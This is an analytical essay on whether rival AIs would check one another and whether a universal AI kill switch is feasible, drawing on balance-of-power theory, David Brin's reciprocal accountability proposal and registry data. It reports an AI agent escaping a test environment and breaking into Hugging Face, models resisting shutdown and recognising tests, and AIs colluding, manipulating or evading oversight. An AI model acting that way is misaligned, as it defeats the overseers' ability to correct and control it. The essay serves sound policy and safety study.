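# Would competing AIs keep one another in check, and could a universal AI kill switch work?

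## The two questions and how they are connected

The debate over how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe includes two questions. Would rival AIs of similar strength restrain one another, as rival states, firms and lawyers often do? And should the world be able to switch all advanced AI off? Engineers can treat these questions separately. For example, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, lists "Multi-Agent Stability" and "Interruptibility" as separate principles in its guidance on AI agents. In policy the questions are harder to separate, because the answer to either one affects how much the other matters.

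The case for a kill switch depends partly on how well competing AIs check one another. If they do so reliably, a dangerous AI would face others of comparable strength, working for people with good reason to stop it. A switch that stopped every AI would stop these defenders too, and give whoever held it a power that no rival could match. If the checks fail because rivals collude, fight, or take growing risks to keep up with each other, little would be lost by stopping the defenders, and a switch may be the last resort. Many real cases probably lie between these two. For example, rivalry might contain a criminal with a capable chatbot but do nothing about two governments in a race.

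A kill switch, in this debate, is a prepared means of stopping an AI system quickly, at any level from one process to a whole data centre. A universal kill switch would stop all advanced AI everywhere, whoever runs it. Nobody has built one. Factories have a single switch that shuts off every machine, but for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality", as Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

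British ministers have publicly linked the two questions. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords called for an international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A minister replied that the country's best protection was to become a leader in developing and deploying AI, according to *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026). In September the Cabinet Office rejected a proposed "last-resort power" to shut AI down, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026). It reasoned that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC story quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

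That is a complaint about selective restraint, which binds only those who comply. It is a strong objection to a national switch but would not apply to one that reached every country, so it matters a great deal whether a universal switch is possible. Andy Burnham has since called for an international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems, including the ability to tell when one is going wrong and step in (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 30 November 2026).

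Lawmakers turned to the kill switch in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Within days, two members of the US House introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). British peers and MPs soon took their own proposal to Parliament. The public was also worried. In a poll cited in Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

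### Models, weights, agents and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips and data centres that developers need to train and run a model are usually called compute.

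All that spending produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone who holds them can copy them exactly, at a tiny fraction of what the training cost, and load the copies onto as many machines as have suitable chips. Each copy runs independently, so shutting one down does not affect the rest. The holder can also move a model by copying the weights to a second machine, starting the model there and deleting the original. Unlike a factory machine, an AI model may be in thousands of places at once, some of them unknown to the people looking for it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that defenders already have security tools for sealing off a rogue system once they have located it. Locating it is easy inside one company but may be very hard across the world.

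A developer's control over a model depends largely on who has the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private and runs the model on machines it controls, which customers reach over the internet. It can therefore watch for abuse, refuse a customer or stop the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report, estimates that open-weight models take only a few months to catch up with closed ones.

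A model's abilities can spread even if its weights are never copied. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's skill. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its V3 model on outputs from its R1 model, not counting the cost of V3's original training. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it does help other developers follow.

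An AI agent is a computer system that can plan and act towards a goal on its own. Developers make one by connecting a model to software that gives it tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. An agent can break into a computer on another continent while its model is still running in the developer's data centre, and the developer can then end the break-in by stopping the model. If the agent has copied the model's weights to a machine elsewhere, stopping the original is no longer enough.

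Chips are much harder to copy than weights. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China about 15%. This concentration gives a kill switch clear targets, since large data centres are few and conspicuous. It also raises doubts about how many rivals of "similar strength" there are, because the American share is five times China's, although several American companies compete with each other within that share. The concentration may matter less in future, because developers are learning to spread training across several sites, which lets less wealthy actors build powerful systems.

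### Four different threats

Arguments about AI rivalry and kill switches tend to group several dangers together, as does some of the legislation. A British kill-switch amendment, whose text the campaign group ControlAI hosts, would require ministers to report every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies. Its list includes both "adversarial uses of AI systems by state and non-state actors" and the capabilities of autonomous AI systems for cyberattacks. A hostile government with an obedient AI is a different problem from an AI that obeys nobody, and a remedy for one may be useless against the other.

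Misuse is harm that an AI does while obeying a person who wants the harm. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Britain may have had a serious case in the autumn of 2026, when someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions' systems. The Prime Minister's Office said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools, though the investigations were still going on. Making AIs more obedient does nothing about this threat, since the AI is already doing what its user asks. The main question is whether a defender's AI can neutralize the attacker's with the resources the defender has, and the later argument over defensive and hostile AI is mostly about that. A kill switch works against an attacker who rents a closed model, because the company can cut the customer off. It probably does not work against an attacker who runs open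 weights on a private machine, and the call to "fight fire with fire" is most persuasive in that case.

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Definitions differ on how far outside it must be. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the US bill's "loss-of-control scenario" covers a risky action that the developer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report judged that AI systems could not yet pose that danger, but its evidence stopped in December 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in. By September 2026, researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, according to Bomey and Sabin (2026) in *The solution to the AI safety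 crisis is more AI*. Such an incident can be far milder than a lasting escape, so the number is a better guide to how often things go wrong than to how severe the problems are.

Two of the later arguments about rivalry are mainly about rogue AI: the proposal that AIs should hold one another to account, and the objection that they might collude instead. Most people who ask for a kill switch also have rogue AI in mind. The worry is that the system will resist being shut down. The United Nations panel notes that AI systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid a shutdown, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. A switch that worked in a test might therefore fail in an emergency.

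A different danger arises if one state or company gains a lead that nobody can contest. This could happen even if the AI works properly and obeys its owners. The panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". A balance of power, in which the other actors can and will combine against anyone who tries to dominate, is meant to prevent this. However, it may lead to escalation, with each side answering the other's move with a more dangerous one. A kill switch is a poor defence here because the leader has no reason to use it on its own systems, and if the leader also controls the switch for everyone else's, it gains another means of dominance.

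Finally, harm can occur without anyone intending it. If every company would like to spend longer on safety tests but expects its competitors not to, each one cuts its tests short, and all of them run risks that none would have chosen. Something similar can happen between AI agents that are individually well behaved, and the panel lists interactions between multiple agents as a possible source of new risks. More rivals of equal strength could easily make this worse, which is the main claim of those who fear ungoverned competition. A kill switch also has no obvious target when no single system is at fault. Shutting down every system would stop the harm, but it would also stop every useful service that depended on AI by then.

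### Who competes, and how it could end

"Competing AIs" may refer to states that use AI against each other, firms that sell AI, or AI systems pursuing their own goals. The term "AI actor" covers any party whose AI capability matters in the contest, whether a state, a company, a criminal group, or an AI system acting on its own. The broad term is convenient, but it makes it easy to apply a conclusion about one kind of actor to another without noticing.

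When people compete by means of obedient AIs, the restraint has to come from the people. Governments fear retaliation, companies fear lawsuits and lost customers, and there is a long history of both to learn from. The executives who told Bomey and Sabin that more AI is the surest answer to the security crisis were mostly thinking of this sort of contest, in which firms deploy AI tools to find and stop hostile agents. The science-fiction writer David Brin instead proposes that AIs police one another as opposing lawyers do. This would require the AIs to be rivals in their own right, with something to gain by exposing each other and something to lose by being exposed. It is uncertain whether they would be. Two AIs on opposite sides of a dispute may be copies of the same weights, which has no precedent among states or law firms.

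People who disagree about these questions also have different outcomes in mind. One is a singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective rival anywhere. It might be a government, a company or an AI, and it might rule well or badly, but nobody could correct it. The other is a multipolar outcome, in which several AI actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. This term describes how power is distributed, not how the actors behave. They might settle into a stable order in which none gains by attacking. They might go to war, and a clear winner could become a singleton. Or they might compete peacefully, each making sensible choices, while the overall result drifts away from what any of them wanted.

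In a multipolar world, where no actor can dictate to the rest, a universal kill switch can exist only if every actor agrees to it and keeps to the agreement. An actor that could impose the switch on all the others would already be close to being a singleton.

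## What a balance of power is and what it needs

The idea that rivals will stop any one of them from becoming a singleton is much older than AI. Political scientists call it balance-of-power theory and developed it largely to explain why no state ever conquered the whole of modern Europe. The theory makes demanding assumptions about the rivals, and AI actors meet only some of them.

The best-known version of balance-of-power theory is Kenneth Waltz's, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). John Mearsheimer, another scholar of the realist school, sets out its two assumptions in *Reckless States and Realism*. States live in anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them, and their main aim is to survive. A state has nobody to protect it if a neighbour grows strong enough to conquer it, so it watches its rivals' strength closely and tries to stay a little ahead of them.

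If one state becomes much more powerful than the rest, the others can build up their own strength, often by copying its weapons and methods. Waltz called this internal balancing. They can also ally against it, which is external balancing. He thought these responses made lasting domination by one power nearly impossible in any century. Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) quotes his analogy: "as nature abhors a vacuum, so international politics abhors unbalanced power".

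*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) counts a state's action as balancing only if it is meant to check a potential hegemon, a power that could dominate the whole system. Many alliances and arms build-ups do not meet this definition. A state that allies with the potential hegemon to defeat a troublesome neighbour is doing the opposite of balancing, even if the alliance looks sensible at the time. By the same standard, an AI company that builds a better model to win customers is not balancing.

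### How it differs from similar ideas

Whether there is a balance of power depends on how much power each actor has and on what the others would do if one of them pulled ahead. The actors do not need to be equally strong. Several weak states can balance a strong one if they combine, and two equally strong states may do nothing while a third overtakes them both.

Deterrence is narrower than a balance of power. It means discouraging an opponent from a particular act by threatening a response that would hurt the opponent more than the act would benefit it. A small country with nuclear weapons may deter a superpower from invading it but be unable to stop that superpower from dominating everyone else.

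Constitutional checks work because the parties share an authority. A court can strike down a president's order because both hold office under the same constitution and officials generally obey it. The states Waltz describes can rely only on their own strength and their allies. AI companies are in some ways more like the court than like those states, since governments can fine them or close them down.

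Market competition also differs from a balance of power, because firms can compete without restraining each other's power. A firm with a much better product can take most of a market without its competitors joining forces against it, and when someone breaks up a monopoly, it is usually a regulator. Competition may keep several strong firms in business, which would help a balance to form.

A balance of power is also not the same as peace. States have fought large wars to preserve one, and a shift in power can cause a war. Kaufman and colleagues treat the idea that equal power leads to peace as a separate theory and leave it aside.

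### The historical record

Waltz took his evidence mostly from Europe and the global system that grew out of it, but he claimed that his rule held everywhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) checks that claim against eight cases, which a companion book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth describes at length. Six of the cases cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states facing Persia, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The other two cover the rise of Rome.

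The theory did badly in these cases, where Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". The book also draws on a larger set of more than forty state systems across 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press, balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common in this set, and most systems drifted towards domination by one power, which sometimes lasted for centuries. Europe, where the theory originated, was the exception.

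How bad this looks for Waltz's theory depends partly on what counts as domination. The editors class a system as hierarchical if one power dominates most of it, so Rome qualifies even though it never conquered the Parthian Empire to its east. A defender of Waltz could reply that Parthia was doing some balancing, but that didn't save the states Rome had already conquered. The reply also doesn't apply to China, where the state of Qin had absorbed all its major rivals by 221 BC, even though those rivals had earlier balanced successfully against two other rising kingdoms, Wei and Qi.

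The book gives several reasons why balancing fails. Stopping a hegemon benefits everyone, so each state is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Some join the stronger side for a share of the spoils, and a clever hegemon encourages this by buying off its opponents one at a time. States are often unsure which rival is the real danger, and a coalition against the old leader may allow a new one to take its place. States can be slow to copy the leader's reforms because those reforms hurt powerful people at home. Domination also becomes more likely when a conqueror can easily use what it has taken to grow stronger.

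Some balances survived because new powers joined them. Europe's lasted partly because Russia and later the United States joined from the edges to oppose whichever state was rising at the centre.

Few scholars who have looked at this evidence keep the theory in its full form. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and concluded, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that its stronger versions could not survive. He thought a weaker version might, in which states feel pressure to balance but often fail to produce a balance. Mearsheimer, a milder critic, thinks Waltz was better at explaining how states should behave than how they do behave. Both views allow for balancing among AI actors, but neither gives a reason to expect it to happen automatically.

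### What balancing requires, and whether AI has it

These failures suggest that rivals can keep one another in check only if they can see each other's strength, have time to respond, are willing to accept the losses that responding brings, and have a way to undo or contain a rival's lead.

An AI actor's strength is partly visible. Large data centres show up in satellite photographs, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates their power from details such as the size of the cooling equipment. These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Outsiders can also test any model that a company releases, but they can't test one that it keeps for its own use or see a better training method in a photograph. A follower could therefore believe it was four months behind when it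 was a year behind, which is the sort of mistake that let earlier hegemons pull too far ahead for their rivals to catch.

Time is scarcer. Huawei's buildings at its Horinger site in Inner Mongolia have taken about two years on average to go from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both figures held, a rival that noticed a threatening data centre and started building its own would finish when the largest data centre had about ten times as much capacity as when the rival began. Some builders can move much faster. At Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the first cluster of chips was running less than eight months after crews began clearing land. Rivals can respond more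 quickly with software, because a developer can copy a method in weeks if it knows what to copy.

A balance of power also needs someone to pay for it. Colossus 2 has cost an estimated $35.8 billion, and few actors can spend that much to match a rival. Those that can may prefer to profit from the rival. SpaceXAI lets Anthropic, a direct competitor, use Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). This is ordinary business, but it resembles the historians' finding that an actor able to hold a rival back may earn more by supplying it. Geography could make the problem worse. A conqueror's neighbours usually had the strongest reason to resist, because they were next in line. A powerful AI can reach every country over the internet, so no country is obviously next and each can wait for another to act.

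Whether rivals can undo a lead depends on what the lead consists of. They can easily copy ideas and model weights, but not chips. The country that leads in chips can also use export controls to hold back the country behind it, which is the opposite of balancing. Rivals might instead sabotage the leader's projects, though that could provoke the conflict they hoped to avoid. A lead is hardest to undo when the leader can use it to get further ahead. A conqueror could use captured land to raise a bigger army, and an AI developer might use its AI to build a better one.

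### A worked example

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower. The numbers in this example are invented. One point is the progress a developer makes in an ordinary month, so the follower starts at 0 and the leader at 6.

Under steady growth, each developer gains 6 points every six months, so a follower that is six months behind the leader always trails by 6 points.

Now suppose each developer's AI helps with its research, so that every half-year the developer gains its usual 6 points plus a bonus equal to its score at the start of that half-year. Over two years, the leader climbs from 6 to 18, 42, 90 and then 186, while the follower climbs from 0 to 6, 18, 42 and then 90. The follower still reaches each score exactly six months after the leader, but the gap between them has grown from 6 points to 96.

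Methods can also leak. Published papers, departing staff, distillation and theft may all pass the leader's knowledge to the follower. Suppose that at the end of each half-year the follower closes a fixed share *s* of whatever gap there is. If the gap would have multiplied by *m* without any leaks, then

new gap = *m* × (1 − *s*) × old gap.

Under steady growth *m* is 1, and in the case above, where AI speeds up research, it is 2. The gap shrinks whenever *m* × (1 − *s*) is less than 1.

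| Months from the start | Steady growth, no leaks | Steady growth, half leaks | AI speeds research, no leaks | AI speeds research, a quarter leaks | AI speeds research, half leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 1.5 | 24 | 13.5 | 6 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.8 | 48 | 20.3 | 6 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.4 | 96 | 30.4 | 6 |

*Gap between leader and follower, in points (invented numbers).*

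When growth is steady, even a slow leak of the leader's methods eventually closes the gap. When AI speeds up research this much, the follower gains ground only if leaks give it more than half of the leader's advantage every half-year. If the leader starts keeping its methods secret when its AI becomes useful for research, a gap that was closing could start to widen.

So far the follower has had the same speed-up as the leader, only later. It may not get that speed-up if it has too few chips to run large numbers of AI researchers. A follower that keeps to the ordinary 6 points and gains nothing from leaks is at 24 after two years, while the leader is at 186. The follower would need another thirteen and a half years to reach 186.

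Real progress would not keep doubling forever. If the leader ran into a limit, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that nobody can speed up, the follower would eventually reach the same limit and the gap would close. The balance of power would survive only if the leader could not overturn it before then. A six-month lag is harmless if the leader's AI is only slightly better at everything, but it could be decisive if that AI can disable the follower's.

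### How capability is spread in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. In a table running to May 2026, Epoch AI put leading models from four American developers within about four points of one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. Their margins of error overlap.

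Scores have since risen a great deal, but the leading models are still close. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later Epoch reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied it.

Chinese developers are further back. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to fourteen months. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Open-weight models lag further in cyber capabilities, which matter more for attack and defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding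 that the leading open-weight model in this area, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The four-month lag corresponded to an 8-point gap, or about seven months of progress at the usual rate. The gap was probably this large because the frontier was moving unusually fast. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from 150 in October 2025 to 162 in April 2026, and at that pace 8 points takes between four and five months. Open-weight developers' lag in months was nearly steady while the leaders' advantage in points grew, a mild version of what happens in the worked example. The index cannot show whether AI-assisted research caused the faster progress, since the leaders were also adding chips quickly.

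Computing power is spread far less evenly than model scores. Epoch measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 81,000 and Colossus 2, in the United States, has about 1,112,000, so Horinger has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. It has 18% of the power supply and cost 18% as much, so Huawei gets about two-fifths as much computing from each megawatt and each dollar. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Colossus 2 should reach 1,824,000 a year earlier, which would leave the ratio almost unchanged. Colossus 2 is no longer the largest site by power, because by November 2026 the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon and Anthropic share, had passed it, with 1,037 megawatts to 946.

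Comparing two sites overstates the gap between the countries, which is about five to one by the United Nations panel's figures for large AI supercomputers. But the gap in new chips is wider. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, as Huawei, and Epoch AI expects this to fall to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two gives an overall computing advantage of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei is catching up, but it is so far behind that its chips are unlikely to create parity this decade.

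American developers also have unequal amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and Anthropic had far less at the end of 2025. Anthropic's models have still kept up with OpenAI's, so a developer with moderately fewer chips can remain competitive. Nobody has yet shown that a developer with a very large shortage can do the same.

### Whether near-parity amounts to a balance

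The leading American laboratories are close rivals, but they do not form a balance of power. Each tries to overtake whoever is in front, which often has the same effect as internal balancing because no laboratory can count on keeping a lead for long. But they do little external balancing. If one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than the others', its rivals would have no alliance to call on and no agreed way to slow it down, and some of them might be renting chips to that company.

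The American laboratories also have a government above them, which Waltz's states do not. That government could restrain a laboratory that became too powerful, probably more effectively than its competitors could. But it could also take control of several laboratories at once, and their near-equality would then protect nobody outside the United States. Parity between companies in one country is therefore poor evidence of a balance between countries.

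Still, parity is worth having because it means other developers have AI good enough to examine a leader's claims or help defend against its systems, and customers and governments have other suppliers to choose from. But such close competition may also lead companies to cut their safety tests short.

The theory fits the United States and China better. Neither has an authority above it, and each has reason to fear the other's dominance. China is balancing internally, as Waltz described, by copying methods and building its own chips and data centres. So far this has kept its models within months of the frontier. If AI-driven research comes to depend mainly on how many chips a country can run, China's shortage of chips will matter much more than its models' lag of a few months, and its position could resemble that of the follower who needs thirteen and a half years.

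## AIs that hold one another to account

A balance between states or companies depends on people noticing a threat and responding in time. Brin expects AIs to become too fast for that, so he wants them to restrain each other directly. He made this case in a 2023 WIRED article, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, and developed it in a book, *AIlien Minds* (Brin, 2026). The book came out in March 2026, and he updates it almost monthly.

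Brin calls his method reciprocal accountability, meaning that rivals of similar ability watch for, expose and penalise one another's misconduct. He argues that nothing else has ever restrained powerful people, who found ways around moral codes and written laws but had more trouble with equally clever competitors. Modern societies use this by setting elites against each other in markets, courts, science, elections and sport, with rules to limit cheating. On his web page for the book, *AiLIEN MINDS*, he lists kill switches among the popular remedies that ignore this history, though he grants that some of those remedies have merit.

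### Brin's proposal

According to Brin, most people picture AI in one of three ways: a few institutions own the AIs, as lords once owned land; the AIs copy themselves throughout the internet; or they merge into a single ruler, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. In a follow-up post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023), he says that rivalry between AIs is impossible in all three cases, because a corporation's AI serves the corporation, an AI that spreads without limit has no clear boundary, and a merged AI has no competitors.

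Brin proposes separate AIs of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name. Any highly capable AI that wanted to be trusted would also keep a "soul kernel", a small identifying part of itself, in a specific piece of computer memory at a known location. It could do most of its work elsewhere. Before dealing with it, a customer or another AI would query that memory to confirm its identity, and would refuse to deal if no confirmation came back. A less capable AI could have a registered one vouch for it. Brin wants the kernel in hardware because he expects AIs to learn to forge any identity that consists only of code, perhaps even one on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

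An AI that exposed another's wrongdoing would earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources. A court or the owner of the host computer could take away the offender's kernel. The offender would then have to find another trusted host, offer a better version of itself, or live as an outlaw. Losing a kernel is a weaker sanction than a kill switch, since an AI without one can still run. But the sanction works because many parties separately refuse to deal with the offender, so nobody has to hold a master switch.

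Brin's WIRED essay does not specify the court procedure. The book adds "disputation arenas", which are formal contests modelled on courtrooms, scientific peer review and markets, according to a summary by Anthropic's Claude. Brin posted the summary and called it accurate in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026).

Brin does not number the steps of his argument, but it seems to need all of these premises:

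1. Only AIs will be fast enough to catch AIs.
2. AIs can be kept separate from one another.
3. They can be kept roughly equal in strength.
4. Exposing a rival pays an AI better than joining it.
5. People can tell a true accusation from a false one.
6. A penalised AI cannot simply leave.

### Speed

Institutions already govern some machines that act much faster than they do. Trading programs buy and sell shares in a fraction of a second, and regulators use the records to punish manipulation months later. Punishing manipulation afterwards may be enough when the records are good and the damage can be repaired.

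The reply is that AI agents will make far more decisions than anyone can review, and some of the damage will be permanent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add in *How to Count AIs* that close supervision defeats the purpose of an agent, because a person who checks every decision might as well make the decisions themselves. This is a good argument for using AIs as monitors but a weaker one for rivalry between them, because a company could have an obedient AI watch its other AIs without giving the monitor a name, property or anything to compete for.

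### Separate identities

A registry has to decide what counts as one AI, and the obvious answers can fail. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, even though they look the same in both.

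Copies of an AI model raise the same problem, and nobody knows how much models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models care. The evidence is thin, because a change in a prompt's wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

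A company must register any subsidiary it sets up, but an AI agent can currently create further agents with no registration and no record of whose authority they act under, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that every agent in a market should have an unforgeable digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity, and that the same rule should cover any agents it helps to create.

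That would tell a court which human to pursue. To deter the AI itself, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It would have a secret digital key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the A-corp's act. The AI in charge could give its copies and helpers limited authority, such as permission to spend up to $100. If it gave full control to an AI with different goals, it could lose everything the A-corp owned, so it would have reason to share control only with AIs that shared its goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that careless A-corps would go broke, and that each survivor would behave like a single agent that a fine could deter.

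An A-corp looks more robust than a soul kernel alone, because an AI that might let a stranger use its identity would be more reluctant to share its bank account. But two A-corps with separate accounts may still have the same goals if copies of one model run both.

### Equal strength

Brin's rewards could undermine the equality among AIs that his proposal depends on. If exposing a rival earns an AI more processing power, and that power helps it catch the next offender, the AI that is best at catching offenders will grow more powerful than the others.

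Brin proposes that a large, well-behaved AI would earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs that could compete on fair terms. He admits that this part "could be tricky", and he doesn't explain who would make the AI split if it preferred to stay large.

If the registry counts each copy of an AI as an individual, an AI that runs a million copies of itself has a million witnesses to speak in its defence. Counting all the copies as one individual removes these false witnesses, but that individual is vastly stronger than a competitor with a thousand copies. Splitting it into a thousand registered AIs, each with a thousand copies, makes the sizes equal, but those AIs may all have the same goals and no wish to expose each other.

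AIs may not need to be strictly equal to keep one another in check. In *The Ultimate Team-Up*, by Smart, Vivancos and colleagues, the futurist John Smart expects millions of small personal AIs to push back when a large institutional one overreaches. A weaker AI can also catch a stronger one when checking a piece of work is easier than doing it. But the small AIs would need to act together, and they would be poor checks on a large AI if its owner also supplied the model they ran on.

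### Exposing a rival or joining it

An AI that catches a rival stealing can report the theft or ask for a share. Brin is aware of this and added a passage to the book about a study in which, by his account, competing agents drifted towards manipulation, collusion and sabotage (Brin, 2026). He relies on rewards to make reporting the better choice.

How large must the rewards be? Suppose an offender will lose 100 units if anyone exposes it, and the reward for exposing it is 30. (These numbers are invented.) If only one rival knows, the offender can offer it 50 to keep quiet, and both do better than they would if the rival reported. If four rivals know, each will want more than 30, so silence costs more than 120 and the offender is better off confessing. In general, an offender can afford to buy silence only if

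number of witnesses × reward < loss from exposure.

Bribery is also risky, because a rival can take the money and report the offence anyway, although the offender can reduce that risk by paying in instalments. The scheme can still work when an AI bribes a rival to stay silent, provided that the rewards are large and several AIs are likely to notice the offence. Those AIs must be separate, because a single bribe could silence one AI operating under several names.

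### True and false accusations

Large rewards make lying more attractive too. Suppose a false accusation has a chance *q* of succeeding, and that a failed one costs the accuser a penalty. Lying pays on average when

*q* × reward > (1 − *q*) × penalty.

If the reward for a successful accusation is 30 and the penalty for a failed one is 10, an AI gains on average by lying when it has more than a 25% chance of fooling the judges. If the reward rises to 60 to discourage bribes, a 15% chance is enough. Harsher penalties would raise the required chance again, but they would also deter honest accusers who were unsure of their case.

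The closest thing to a field test is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where AI agents have identities and others can rate them. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on two others soon after. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake identities (Sybils). On the blockchain with the most ratings, removing the suspect reviewers left 87% of rated agents with no valid ratings.

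It typically cost less than six cents to invent or destroy a reputation. The registry can report an agent's average rating, and it puts almost no limit on how high or low one rating can be. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero.

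These results are bad for open registries, but Brin's version might do better. Anyone could rate an ERC-8004 agent without putting up money or showing that they had dealt with it. The standard's designers expected users to filter out unreliable reviewers, but the services to help them do so did not yet exist. Requiring separate hardware for each identity would make fake reviewers much more expensive.

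*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes another repair, in which agents post a bond that they forfeit if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) raises the possibility that bonds could backfire if they are too large, because tying up the money might cost an agent more than honest work earns, but leaves this for future research. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a payment system that limits the damage when a reputation is false, because a cheat who invents more identities cannot increase the total amount that honest agents will risk on them as a group.

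None of this settles what to do about an accusation that no human can follow. Some of these accusations can still be tested. If one AI accuses another of hiding a back door in a huge program, it can supply the input that opens the door, and anyone can try it without understanding the code. But there may be no such test if the accusation is that an AI has slanted thousands of pieces of advice, each defensible by itself, to increase its own influence. Judges could ask several AIs separately and see whether they agree, but people would then be relying on the AIs' verdict instead of telling true accusations from false ones themselves. Brin seems willing to accept this, writing that "there comes a point when you must trust your children."

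### Leaving the system

An AI that loses its good reputation may not need one. It could work for criminals, run on stolen computing time, or come back under another name. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that their owners can transfer, so an offender might be able to buy an identity with a clean record.

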